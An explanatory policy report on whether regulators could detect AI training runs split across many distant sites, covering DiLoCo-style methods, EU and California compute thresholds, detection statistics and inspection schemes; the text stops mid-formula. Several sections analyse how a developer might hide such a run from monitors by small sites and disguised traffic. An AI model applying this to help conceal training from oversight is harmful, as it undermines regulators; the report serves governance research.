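# Can Distributed AI Training Be Detected?

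## What is distributed training, and which rules depend on noticing it?

Distributed training means training one AI model on computers at several distant sites, linked by long-distance connections instead of the short, very fast cables inside a single data centre. Large AI companies have begun to do it because one site can rarely draw enough electricity for their biggest models. Several laws and proposals put duties on anyone who trains a model with more than a set amount of computing. These rules tend to rely on a training run of that size needing a building too large and power-hungry to hide. That may no longer hold if a developer can spread the same run over many small sites, and nobody has yet shown whether an outsider could find such a run.

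### How a model learns, and why the chips sit together

A language model predicts what comes next in a text using a very long list of numbers called parameters. Training adjusts these numbers. The computer takes a batch of text, compares the model's predictions with the words that actually follow, and calculates how a small change in each parameter would change the error. The results for all the parameters make up the gradient. The computer then moves each parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the error and repeats this with the next batch, often for tens of thousands of steps.

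Developers and lawmakers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, or arithmetic operations on real numbers. A standard estimate is six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens would take about 6 × 10^24 FLOP.

No single chip could do that much work in a useful time, so developers make many copies of the model and give each copy a different share of every batch. After each step the copies average their gradients and apply the same correction, which keeps them identical. Engineers call this data parallelism. The averaging requires a lot of communication, because a gradient holds one number for every parameter, and each copy must send its gradient and receive the average before the next step can begin. *DiLoCo*, a 2023 Google DeepMind paper by Douillard, Feng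 and colleagues, describes the practical result as several thousand devices drawing power in one place and exchanging data at every step over high-bandwidth cables.

A rough calculation shows why ordinary internet lines would be too slow. At two bytes per number, the gradient of a 100-billion-parameter model takes up 200 gigabytes. Robi Rahman of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in California that works on AI risk, compares modern data-centre connections of 400 gigabits per second or more with a consumer line of 100 megabits per second (*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, 2026). Sending one gradient would take four seconds at 400 gigabits per second and about four and a half hours on the consumer line. Over 100,000 steps, sending the gradients on the consumer line would take about fifty years.

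### Working alone for H steps

Low-communication training removes most of these exchanges. A node here means all the hardware at one site. DiLoCo, the best-known such method, works as follows.

1. Every node starts from the same parameters and has its own share of the training text.
2. Each node trains alone for H ordinary steps, where H is typically in the hundreds. The copies drift apart.
3. Each node subtracts its new parameters from those it started with and sends the difference.
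4. A coordinator, or the nodes among themselves, average the differences and use the average to correct the shared parameters.
5. Every node replaces its own copy with the corrected one and begins another H steps.

Each of k nodes starts a round with the shared parameters θ, and node i ends it with θ_i. The average difference is Δ = (1/k) Σ (θ − θ_i). In the simplest version, the new shared parameters are θ − Δ, which is the average of all the copies. DiLoCo adds momentum, so each correction also includes part of the corrections from earlier rounds.

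The difference that a node sends has one number per parameter, just as a gradient does, so each exchange carries about as much data as before. A run of N steps needs N exchanges under the conventional method but only N/H under this one, so total traffic falls by about a factor of H. In the example above, H = 500 reduces the number of exchanges from 100,000 to 200, and the sending time from fifty years to about five weeks. Later versions reduce the load further by compressing what the nodes send, or by exchanging the parameters a portion at a time while training continues.

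Copies that train apart for too long drift, learning different things, and their average may be worse than any of them. Douillard and colleagues measured this effect on small models. In their main test, eight nodes trained a model of 150 million parameters for 64,000 steps and exchanged data every 500 steps (H = 500), or only 128 times. The test measured perplexity, which is how badly a model predicts text (lower is better). DiLoCo reached 15.02, against 15.30 for conventional training with the same computing, the same data and an exchange at every step. Raising H from 50 to 1,000 made perplexity only 2.9% worse. The main test began from a model that had already had 24,000 steps of ordinary training, though starting from scratch made perplexity only slightly worse. Their largest model had 400 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. According to Rahman, the largest published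 run in the DiLoCo family has since reached about 72 billion.

The idea is older than DiLoCo. Rahman traces it to local SGD (SGD is stochastic gradient descent, the step-by-step procedure described above). Stich (2018), in *Local SGD Converges Fast and Communicates Little*, noted that others had already tried such schemes under various names, but that a proof was missing. He supplied one for convex problems, in which the error forms a single bowl with one lowest point. In these problems, K machines that average only occasionally can still learn about K times as fast as one, and the permissible gap between exchanges grows with the square root of the number of steps. A neural network's error surface does not have this shape, so the proof is encouraging but does not guarantee the same result for neural networks. DiLoCo is a variant of federated averaging, which McMahan and colleagues published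 in 2017. Most earlier work had exchanged data at least every 20 steps, and the new finding in 2023 was that language models tolerate gaps of hundreds of steps. All of this is in the open literature, so a rule cannot count on the technique staying rare.

### One developer or a crowd

Writers on the subject use "distributed" and "decentralised" almost interchangeably, and the confusion matters for detection. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) proposed a clearer distinction in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*. In distributed training, a central entity coordinates work across distant pools of hardware. Their example is GPT-4.5, which OpenAI trained across several data centres. In decentralised training, a community contributes the machines and no central entity is in charge. Their example is INTELLECT-1, whose contributors joined over the internet from different continents, although they add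 that no training protocol had yet become fully decentralised.

Only the distributed kind, in which one developer controls all the machines, ever needs secrecy. A community run depends on volunteers, so its organisers have to announce it, publish the software and let strangers join. A regulator can read the announcement or join too, but may find no one to order to stop the run. A developer who controls all the machines doesn't have to tell anyone outside the project. Most who train this way have nothing to hide. Kryś and colleagues put the power demand of the largest runs well above 100 megawatts, about what 80,000 households use, and expect this to push more companies to train across several sites. Anyone looking for a hidden run would therefore have to pick it out from many lawful ones.

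### The rules that depend on knowing

The two main laws in force, one European and one Californian, measure a model by the total computation used to train it, wherever the chips are, so spreading a run over fifty sites does not take it outside either law. But it gives the developer a chance to avoid disclosing the run without being noticed.

The European Union's AI Act has the lower threshold. A general-purpose model is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", and so to pose systemic risk, once its cumulative training computation exceeds 10^25 FLOP, according to the European Commission's *Article 51* page (text consolidated to 27 July 2026). Its provider must then evaluate the model's safety and red-team it, which means deliberately attacking it to find weaknesses. (Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission Publishes Guidelines on Obligations for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025)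 gives a much lower figure, 10^23 FLOP, as one sign that a model is general-purpose at all.) Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the 10^25 threshold or learning that it will. Without a notice, the Commission may still designate a model of which it "becomes aware", but the only means of becoming aware that Article 52 names is an alert from a scientific panel.

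Article 51 has applied since 2 August 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 51* page. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* (2026) explains that amendments effective from 27 July 2026 postponed other parts of the Act but left the duties for general-purpose models unchanged. The 10^25 threshold may change. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April that experts and EU governments wanted it updated because tens of models would soon pass it, but that the Commission had not committed to doing so. A higher threshold would shorten the list of models but would not make undeclared ones easier to find.

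California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) applies once a model's training reaches 10^26 operations. According to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), the count also includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It mostly requires disclosure, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) lists published governance practices, risk disclosures and incident reports. The law also protects employees who report violations, which gives the state a source of information other than the developer.

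The US federal rule, Executive Order 14110, was in effect from October 2023 to January 2025. According to Rahman's summary, it required developers to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP, or above 10^23 FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. It also required reports of computing clusters above 10^20 operations per second.

The strictest thresholds are only proposals, made in a 2025 draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at MIRI. According to Rahman, the treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and fine-tuning above 10^23, and would allow runs between 10^22 and 10^24 under monitoring. It would also require registration of any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, a common Nvidia data-centre chip. At the rating Rahman uses, 16 H100s at full capacity would need about two years to perform 10^24 operations, so a single unregistered cluster poses little threat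 to the ban, but several training one model together could reach the limit sooner. Scher and colleagues set the registration limit low to make such cooperation difficult, but Rahman argues that newer training methods have made this approach outdated.

### Where the open question comes from

The worry predates Rahman's paper. Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, an essay written after the veto of an earlier California bill, warned that training across sites could make runs "less legible to the state", for instance by keeping each facility's share below a reporting limit. (By "decentralized" the essay means what Kryś and colleagues call distributed.) The essay left open whether this would ever be technically possible. To find out, Rahman built a simulator from published experiments and chose a deliberately hard case, in which a well-funded developer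 uses small nodes and slow connections while a governing body is already searching through internet traffic, power and water use, satellite images and physical inspections. He concluded that such a developer could pass every threshold described above. MIRI, his own institute, published the result on 28 May 2026, and the gap he reports is partly a gap in MIRI's proposal.

This report's question comes from a sentence in Rahman's appendix on countermeasures, which he ranks from least to most promising. Monitoring internet traffic comes second, just after bandwidth caps. He observes that nearly all traffic is now encrypted, so a monitor could use only its volume and routes, and the volumes in his scenarios are smaller than an average American household connection can carry. He then writes: "More research is needed to determine if any training detection methods are feasible", and adds that the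 requirements of the problem "appear to favor evaders".

The phrase "any training detection methods" comes at the end of a discussion of network traffic, though read alone it seems to cover every way of finding a hidden run. Rahman is much more hopeful elsewhere. He concludes that chip registries, whistleblower programmes, short-notice inspections and conventional intelligence work, used together, would make it possible to monitor distributed training again. The narrow claim about traffic could be right even if the broad one is wrong, and he offers no experiment to support either.

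## What must a detector do, and why does the task seem to favour evaders?

A monitor is anyone who tries to discover an undeclared run: a regulator, a treaty body, a cloud company or an intelligence service. To show that a developer has broken a rule, the monitor has to do four things:

1. Find a site where AI chips are running.
2. Recognise the work there as training, and not, for example, as answering users' questions.
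3. Link the site to the others in the same run.
4. Prove that the run as a whole exceeds the threshold.

A method that does well at one of these tasks can be useless for the next. A satellite photograph may show a building full of computers but not what they compute. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, describes "a large leap from locating a data center to determining how it is used". AI chips also do other heavy calculations, such as climate modelling, and Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, knew of no straightforward way to tell these from training. Linking is a separate problem. Rahman points out that a regulator who has found a node may be unable to prove that it belongs to a distributed run.

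The last task is easy to overlook. Suppose a developer spreads a run of 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP evenly over 100 nodes, and a monitor identifies and links 60 of them. The monitor has accounted for only 0.9 × 10^25 FLOP, which is below the European threshold, although the full run is well above it. Shavit also notes that traces from before a run crosses the limit cannot prove a violation, because the developer might have stopped there. He therefore claims only that his proposed inspection scheme would catch runs of at least twice the limit, though a monitor could compensate by setting the scheme's limit at half the legal one.

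A monitor must succeed at all four tasks, so even modest failure rates compound. If it succeeded at each task 80% of the time, independently of the others, it would complete all four only 41% of the time.

An evader, meaning a developer who hides a run that a rule forbids or requires it to declare, also chooses where to hide. It can use secret sites, or use declared data centres and misreport the work. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), a catalogue of 28 ways to verify limits on AI research, lists methods for finding covert projects separately from methods for checking declared chips. Baker and colleagues divide the problem similarly and reason that a careful evader will take the least risky route. A monitor that catches 95% of misuse in declared data centres but only 10% of hidden sites should therefore catch about 10% of careful evaders. This estimate does not hold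 if an evader splits a violation into small parts and uses several routes at once.

### Rare cases and false alarms

Three numbers describe how well a test for nodes will perform. The detection rate is the share of real nodes that the test flags. The false-alarm rate is the share of innocent cases that it flags. The base rate is the share of real nodes among all the cases that the monitor examines. Engineers can estimate the first two in a laboratory, but the base rate depends on conditions outside it. If the base rate is very low, most of the cases flagged by even an excellent test can be innocent.

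Suppose a monitor examines 10 million internet connections, of which 100 belong to nodes. Its test flags 99% of the nodes and only 0.1% of the other connections. It would flag 99 nodes and about 10,000 other connections, so only about 1% of its alarms would be real. For half of them to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 1 in 100,000.

| False-alarm rate | Nodes flagged | Innocent connections flagged | Share of alarms that are real |
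|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 99 | 10,000 | 1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99 | 1,000 | 9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99 | 100 | 50% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99 | 10 | 91% |

If b is the base rate, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are real is bd / (bd + (1 − b)f).

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) describes the same problem in computer security. Axelsson imagined a small network that produces a million log records a day, about 20 of them from break-ins. Even a detector that missed nothing would need a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At that false-alarm rate, detecting only 70% of the break-in records would lower the share of real alarms only from 66% to 58%. In published tests, several detectors had false-alarm rates 10 to 1,000 times too high, though a few came close to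 the required rate. Axelsson also cited studies of power-station and paper-mill operators, which suggested that most stop trusting an alarm system well before half its alarms are false.

However, an alarm does not have to lead straight to a raid. In the example, the monitor has reduced 10 million candidates to about 10,100 and missed only one node. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes the resulting dilemma, in which acting on every signal is expensive but ignoring signals makes the detector pointless. It proposes "waiting-time policies" as a compromise. Another option is to run a second test on the remaining candidates. If its errors were independent of the first test's and equally rare, it would leave 98 nodes and about 10 innocent connections. But independence would be hard to achieve, because a company that copies large files between its offices every night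 might trigger both tests for the same reason.

Statisticians know what the best possible test looks like. For any observation x, such as a week of traffic on one connection, the monitor works out how probable x would be if the connection belonged to a node and how probable it would be if the connection were innocent. It divides the first probability by the second:

L(x) = P(x | node) / P(x | innocent)

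The monitor raises an alarm when this likelihood ratio is above a chosen cut-off. Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved in 1933 that no other test with the same false-alarm rate has a higher detection rate. A lower cut-off catches more nodes but also flags more innocent connections.

The ratio L also shows how strong the evidence must be, because multiplying the odds before an observation by L gives the odds after it. In the example, the odds that a connection belongs to a node start at about 1 to 100,000. An alarm is 990 times as probable for a node as for an innocent connection, so an alarm raises the odds to about 1 to 100. The ratio would have to be about 100,000 to make the odds even.

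The theorem requires the monitor to know both probabilities, which is difficult here. If an evader imitated innocent traffic perfectly, L would equal 1 for every observation, and even the best possible test would do no better than random guessing.

Linking nodes to one another looks even harder. Ten million connections form about 5 × 10^13 pairs, but only 4,950 of these join two of the 100 nodes, about one in 10 billion. A test applied to every pair would need a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 10 billion for half its alarms to be real.

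The monitor can improve these odds by first flagging suspicious connections and then comparing only those with each other. The 10,100 flagged connections form about 51 million pairs, of which 4,851, or roughly one in 10,500, are pairs of nodes. The monitor can also use the fact that nodes come in groups. A pair test with the original rates (99% detection and 0.1% false positives) would link each flagged innocent connection to about 10 others by chance, but each flagged node to more than 100. Such a cluster would stand out if the false links were random, but some would not be, because the branches of a bank or the customers of one backup service also exchange data in step with each other.

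### The case for the evader

Rahman remarks that the problem appears to favour evaders. The argument behind this remark has four premises, some much better supported than others.

One reason the task seems to favour evaders is that innocent users are numerous and their activities varied. When the base rate of evaders is low, most alarms are false. But the base rate depends partly on where the monitor looks. Suppose it could apply the same test to 10,000 sites known to hold AI chips, and all 100 nodes were among them. It would get 99 real alarms and about 10 false ones, so 91% of its alarms would be real, compared with 1% in the earlier example. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a MIRI report (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), recommends tracking chips rather than searching for data centres, partly because most data centres contain no AI chips. Whether a monitor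 can obtain a short and nearly complete list of sites that hold AI chips is an empirical question.

The evader can also study a detector and adapt to it. Axelsson expected intruders to do this once companies began selling detection software, because buyers would learn which patterns it detected. In an evaluation for the US military research agency DARPA, detection rates fell sharply when the testers used attacks that were new to the detectors. An evader who obtains a copy of a fixed test can rehearse in private until they pass, and no monitor can rule that out. But knowing how a test works does not always make it possible to beat. For example, inspections still work when everyone knows that inspectors choose sites at random.

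The third premise, that disguising a run slows it little, is entirely empirical. Rahman holds that an evader can disguise a run's traffic without slowing the training. Scher and Thiergart consider measurements taken at the chips, such as power draw, and give an illustrative case in which making training resemble permitted work doubles the time it takes. They think a state might accept that delay, though a private company racing its competitors might not. Neither estimate comes from an experiment in which one side tried to hide a run and the other tried to find it.

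Finally, the monitor has no confirmed examples of disguised training. It can record innocent activity and lawful distributed runs, but developers with nothing to hide have no reason to disguise their work. Scher and Thiergart raise the same objection to earlier studies in which software successfully identified what chips were doing, because nobody in those studies was trying to fool it. They suggest giving inspectors temporary access to the code, so that they know exactly what the chips are doing while they take measurements. An evader at that site would then have to imitate one specific, approved pattern, which is harder than looking plausible. This remedy requires access to the site, so it doesn't help with sites that nobody has found.

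Logic alone establishes that rare targets require very low false-alarm rates and that nobody can detect a perfect imitation. We have to measure how rare nodes are among the places a monitor can search, how good a real imitation would be, and how much it would cost. After showing how far most intrusion detectors fell short, Axelsson added that proving they could never reach the standard would take just as much work. The qualifier "appear" in Rahman's sentence matters for the same reason.

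### What the evader has to get right

The monitor also has advantages, mostly because the run is long and spread across many sites. An evader must stay hidden at every site until training ends, and one lapse may be enough for the monitor to detect the run. If each of n sites has an independent chance q of being discovered in any month, the chance that all of them stay hidden for m months is (1 − q)^(nm). With 100 sites, 12 months and a monthly risk of 0.1% per site, the chance that none is discovered is about 30%. These numbers are invented too, but they show how a tiny risk grows when repeated 1,200 times.

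Disguise makes this worse for the evader if it slows training. A developer who needs twice as long, or twice as many sites, to finish the same run doubles the exponent, and the chance of staying hidden drops from 30% to 9%. A disguise therefore has to more than halve the risk at each site to be worth such a delay.

The formula assumes that sites fail independently. This is a reasonable assumption for accidents, such as a repair technician becoming suspicious, but a poor one for a statistical test applied to identical nodes. If every node uses the same disguise and it defeats the test at one site, it will probably defeat the test at the other 99.

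Changing the length of the run does little to help the evader. Rahman explains that a shorter run leaves less time for discovery but needs more hardware and more sites. He expects some evaders, including those training the most capable models, to prefer long runs, though he calculates that even six months would be enough to pass the thresholds by a wide margin. Shavit found much the same trade-off for random chip inspections. A longer run needs fewer chips but gives inspectors more chances to sample each one, and the developer's chance of escaping rises by less than 5%.

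Weak evidence also accumulates, because the ratios of independent observations multiply. If a typical day's observations are only 1.1 times as probable for a node as for an innocent user, 121 independent days would give a combined ratio of about 100,000, enough to bring the odds in the earlier example to even. But here too, the observations may not be independent. An office that runs the same backup every night looks equally suspicious every night, and after the first week or two the monitor learns almost nothing new about it.

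Rahman considers inspections especially effective against distributed training because evidence from a single node can expose the wider operation. Stopping the run is harder, because recent training methods carry on when some nodes drop out. He therefore advises inspecting the whole suspected network at once instead of one site at a time.

Shavit calculated how many chips a monitor would have to inspect if a single chip were enough to prove a violation. In a simplified version of his calculation, a fraction φ of all chips carries evidence of the forbidden run, and a monitor that inspects s chips at random finds none of these chips with probability (1 − φ)^s. If one chip in 1,000 carries evidence, about 2,300 inspections give a 90% chance of finding at least one. For a run of 10^25 FLOP somewhere among 10 million chips worldwide, his fuller model requires roughly 232,000 inspections a year.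 If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, that would take about 232 people, fewer than the 280 inspectors the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had in 2021.

False alarms hardly matter in this scheme, because what inspectors find on a chip either matches a forbidden run or does not. But the scheme depends on a nearly complete list of the world's AI chips and on built-in software that keeps a tamper-resistant record of each chip's work, and monitors have neither today. Without them, an inspector who opens a suspicious server still has to do the second task, which is to recognise training.

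### Catching every run, or making evasion a bad bet

A rule can work even if the monitor misses some violations, as long as developers think the risk of being caught is too high. Shavit assumes that developers are what computer scientists call covert adversaries, who want to cheat but will do so only if they can still appear to comply, so a credible chance of discovery may be enough to deter them.

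The chance of discovery needed to deter evasion depends on the stakes. If an evader gains G from an undiscovered run and loses L when caught, evasion is no longer worthwhile once the chance of discovery exceeds G / (G + L). When the loss is nine times the gain, that threshold is 10%. When secrecy is worth $99 million and the only loss is a $1 million fine, the maximum under California's SB 53 according to Rahman, the threshold is 99%. In practice, a company could also lose customers and face closer scrutiny, which may matter far more than the fine.

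How much a developer gains by evading detection depends greatly on the rule. A company that hides a run from the European or Californian authorities mainly avoids disclosure and safety duties, but it pays for less efficient training. Rahman considers that extra cost unattractive under present conditions. Under MIRI's draft treaty, a developer who wanted the model would have no lawful way to get it, so it might accept much greater costs and risks.

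The difficulty of detection also depends on who is hiding the run. A government that suspects a company on its own territory can demand its records and question its staff. But a state that breaks a treaty controls the police, can direct several companies to contribute chips to one run, and can afford expensive concealment. Scher and Thiergart, who assume opponents willing to spend billions of dollars, think a state could probably hide separate clusters of 5,000 chips each. They would like verification to make a forbidden run take more than 100 times as long, but add that weaker measures are still useful in combination. Rahman likewise judges, without measurements, that whistleblower programmes are highly effective against private evaders and weak against states.

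The draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) acknowledges that national technical means (a country's own surveillance, for instance by satellite) would not reveal every dangerous violation. So it adds protection and asylum for whistleblowers, and gives each member the right to demand a challenge inspection, a visit to any location in another member's territory to resolve a suspicion. As a precedent, it cites the IAEA, which required a special inspection after receiving intelligence about North Korea's undeclared plutonium production. Shavit compares refusing an inspection to refusing a financial audit, which is itself a sign of guilt.

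If inspections are available, a remote detector only has to produce a list of places short enough to visit, rather than complete all four tasks. Rahman reports that the United States and Russia inspected each other's nuclear facilities 18 times a year between 2011 and 2022. At that pace, checking all 10,100 alarms in the earlier example would take more than 500 years. With a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, there would be about 200 alarms, half of them real. Inspectors could then make the first three visits within two months and have a seven-in-eight chance of reaching at least one node.

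## How large can a distributed run be, and what traces must it leave?

Inspectors can narrow their search to a short list of suspicious sites only if a hidden run leaves traces that can be measured from outside, and the strength of those traces depends on the size of the run. The largest well-documented run over the ordinary internet used about a twentieth of the computing threshold for the European Union's systemic-risk rules. The evidence about larger runs comes from simulation and arithmetic.

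### The largest runs over the internet

In 2024 Prime Intellect, a company that pools hardware from many owners, trained the 10-billion-parameter model INTELLECT-1 on a trillion tokens. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) puts the run at 6 × 10^22 FLOP. Up to 14 nodes worked independently for about 38 minutes at a time, then spent seven or eight minutes exchanging data, so their chips sat idle for nearly a fifth of the run.

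*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a run that used eight times as much computing. The model has 72.7 billion parameters and was trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens, which Rahman converts to 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP. Anyone with eight Nvidia B200s, a newer and faster chip than the H100, could join without asking permission. A blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain jointly, recorded who took part. Software scored the participants' updates and accepted at most 20 per round. On average, about 17 participants contributed to each round, and at least 70 contributed to the whole run. Each round had 20 minutes of training and 70 seconds of exchanging updates, so the chips were training 94.5% of the time.

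The resulting model was respectable but dated. It scored 67.1% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of school and professional subjects. Meta's Llama 2 70B, which was trained on nearly twice as much text in a conventional data centre, scored 65.6%. The newer model did slightly worse than Llama 2 on several other tests, and the comparison is loose because the two models were trained on different data. The newsletter issue *ImportAI 449* (2026) said that people would have been pleased with such a model in 2023 or 2024, but that it "might be a bit old fashioned in 2026".

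Two companies claim to have gone further. 0G Labs (2026) announced in March that it had trained a 107-billion-parameter model eight months earlier. *DiLoCoX* (Qi, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) supports part of this claim, reporting that its method can pre-train a model of that size over a network of one gigabit per second. But a parameter count does not show how long a model trained. Outsiders could not test the model either, because 0G Labs promised to release it only after a public retraining. MPost's *0G Labs Reports 107B Decentralized AI Breakthrough* (2026) described that retraining as still in progress. The company's own website, 0G, describes DiLoCoX as a framework and Covenant-72B as a downloadable model.

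The other claim comes from Macrocosmos, where Cruz's *Orion-100B* describes what he calls an "early pretraining run" of a 100-billion-parameter model, at roughly 65% of the speed of an equivalent data centre. According to TAO Daily's *Macrocosmos’ Orion-100B Raises the Ceiling for Decentralized AI Training*, the run used 48 Nvidia A100s, an older chip, in five American data centres. At the 30% utilisation that Cruz reports, those chips would need more than three years to match Covenant-72B's total compute. Orion-100B is evidence about the speed of distributed training, and Covenant-72B remains the largest run with a full public account.

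Leading developers work on another scale. The table uses Rahman's figures except for INTELLECT-1, and those for GPT-4 and GPT-5 are outside estimates.

| Model | Training computation (FLOP) | Multiple of Covenant-72B |
|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 6 × 10^22 | 0.1 |
| Covenant-72B | 4.8 × 10^23 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 7 |
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 44 |
| Llama 3.1-405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 79 |
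| GPT-5 | 6.6 × 10^25 | 138 |

Covenant-72B would even have been legal under MIRI's draft treaty, at about half the limit of 10^24 FLOP, though only under monitoring.

The organisers announced all these internet runs, so the runs provide little evidence about how large secret runs are or how to find them.

### How fast they could grow

Epoch AI calculated that the largest decentralised runs had grown 600,000-fold since 2020, or about 20-fold a year, while the largest runs overall had recently grown about fivefold a year. In December 2025 the largest runs overall were still about a thousand times larger than the largest decentralised ones. If both trends continued, decentralised runs would catch up in roughly five and a half years.

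Epoch AI doubts that distributed networks will reach the frontier this decade, mainly because organisers would struggle to gather enough chips. The largest active network it found, the one behind Covenant-72B, had about 1/300 of the computing power of a leading data centre. To estimate how far such a network might grow, Epoch AI looked at two older projects. Folding@home, in which volunteers lent their computers to simulate proteins, could at its peak have performed 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days. Bitcoin's equipment is worth about $30 billion, which would buy a site capable of a run of 3 × 10^27 FLOP. From these cases Epoch AI infers that today's networks could grow 30 to 3,000 times larger.

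Recent growth looks slower than the long-term trend. Covenant-72B's training run, reported in March 2026, used eight times as much compute as INTELLECT-1's, reported in December 2024. That is growth of about fivefold a year. Two runs are too few to establish a new trend, but the difference matters for European regulators. A public internet run would pass 10^25 FLOP around the spring of 2027 at the long-term rate of 20-fold a year, but not until early 2028 at fivefold.

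These limits apply to projects that have to recruit other people's hardware. A company or government that buys its own chips is limited by its budget, and with private cables it could carry out a much larger run. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a hypothetical 10-gigawatt run on 2,000 trillion tokens, which would take about 5 × 10^28 FLOP by the standard estimate. Rahman cites an example with the same power demand, in which 4,800 kilometres of fibre-optic cable connect 23 large data centres. Each would draw more than 400 megawatts on average, and he thinks nobody could hide a site that big. A run can therefore be very large even when its sites are far apart, but a hidden run would have to use much smaller sites.

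### Lost nodes and mixed chips

With many small sites, some will always be out of order. In the original DiLoCo method, the nodes wait for one another at every exchange, so one slow or broken node delays the rest. A Google team led by Arthur Douillard, Keith Rush, Yani Donchev and Zachary Charles removed the waiting in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026). Each group of chips, called a learner, trains continuously and sends its parameters, one portion at a time, to a central synchroniser. The synchroniser waits briefly, then combines whatever has arrived, giving more weight to learners that have processed more text. A learner that has dropped out can copy the current state from another and resume training.

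The team simulated 1.2 million chips, each of which failed once a year on average, so that one failed every 26 seconds. With eight learners, 88% of the computing time went into useful training, compared with 58% for a conventional system that was also designed to work around failures. The two models had almost the same average score on text tests (69.8 and 69.7).

Another experiment combined two generations of Google's chips, with the slowest learners 18% behind the fastest even before the team added random delays. Making every learner wait for the others wasted 16% of the time. The new method wasted none and produced a model of similar quality. Learners could also join or leave during a run, and raising their number from 4 to 16 for part of a run shortened it by 38%.

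A developer would therefore not need one large batch of identical chips, which could attract attention. The opinion article *You Don't Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race* (Fair Observer, 2026) reports that in June the company Pluralis trained an 8-billion-parameter model on thousands of mixed chips, including some from gaming computers.

Google only simulated the runs with millions of chips, and its real hardware had about a thousand. The largest model had 9 billion parameters, and the main experiments used at most 16 learners, so the results do not show that a run could survive on hundreds of hidden sites. Every learner must also stay in contact with the synchroniser, so a monitor that found the synchroniser could use it to find all the learners.

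### What $3.8 billion would buy

In Rahman's simulation, a developer using small, unregistered nodes and connections of 100 megabits per second would need hardware worth about $1.6 million for a run of 10^24 FLOP, $31 million for 10^25 and $3.8 billion for 10^26. These figures exclude electricity, premises and staff.

The most expensive run produces a much weaker model than the run's size suggests. Small nodes cannot hold a large model, so the simulated developer trains a fairly small one on about 51 times the compute-optimal amount of text. Rahman calculates that this model would be only as good as one from 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP of ordinary training, about what GPT-4 used. The same correction reduces the middle case to 6.4 × 10^24 FLOP and hardly changes the cheapest. He assumes that the developer has tens of trillions of tokens of good text, more than anyone has assembled from the open web.

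He thinks his correction is too harsh for moderate overtraining, because developers often choose a smaller model that is cheaper to run. Training methods have also improved about threefold a year since GPT-4, according to a study he cites, so a developer starting now should get a better model from the same amount of computing. Even so, $3.8 billion is a high price for a model much worse than one the same money could produce in one place.

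A distributed run reaches the legal thresholds sooner than Rahman's totals suggest, because his totals leave out the computing that the run wastes, while the European and Californian thresholds count it. In his middle case only 37% of the operations are effective, so the developer performs about 2.7 × 10^25 of them to get 10^25 worth of training. It would reach the European threshold with roughly a third of the hardware that he prices at $31 million. Measured this way, breaking the rule is even cheaper than he suggests, but the developer would have to start hiding sooner and would have a weaker model when it crossed the threshold.

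The reliability of these prices depends mainly on how many copies of the model train side by side. Rahman took his main efficiency estimates from experiments with up to 16 copies and up to 16 billion parameters. He then extrapolated to models 10 to 300 times as large and up to 250 times as many copies. In his simulations, averaging copies that have drifted apart alone wastes between 10% and 85% of the computing. Epoch AI notes that going from one node to eight wastes about a third of the computing. If that pattern held, a run on 10,000 nodes would need six times as much computing as one in a single data centre.

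Covenant-72B partly tests Rahman's model. He had first assumed that nodes could compress what they send 16-fold, but the run achieved 146-fold compression with little loss of quality, so he revised his assumption. However, the run combined at most 20 copies in a round, so it did not test the part of his model that matters most for the expensive case.

The cheapest case is believable because it involves few copies and only about three times the compute used to train Covenant-72B. The $3.8 billion case extrapolates to conditions that nobody has tried. Rahman says the exact values are very uncertain above 10^26 FLOP, but he considers it a robust finding that distributed runs can pass the thresholds.

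### Chips, energy and data

Any distributed run needs chips, electricity, and data exchange between its nodes. The chips and electricity needed can be estimated from the number of operations. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations per second, and training typically achieves perhaps 40% of that. A run of 10^25 FLOP would occupy 800 H100s for a year. At 700 watts each, the chips alone would consume about 5 gigawatt-hours, roughly what 450 households use in a year.

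Splitting the run among many sites reduces the chips and energy needed at each site but raises the total, because distributed training wastes some of the computing. With newer chips, the run would need fewer chips and less energy. A run just above the European threshold could escape notice even in one ordinary building, since 800 chips draw only a little over half a megawatt. Tracing runs by their power demand becomes more promising at 10^26 FLOP and beyond.

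The amount of data depends on different things. If every node holds a full copy of the model, the amount it sends at each synchronisation is

D = P × b / c

where P is the number of parameters, b the number of bytes per parameter before compression, and c the compression factor. Dividing D by the time T from one synchronisation to the next gives the average rate:

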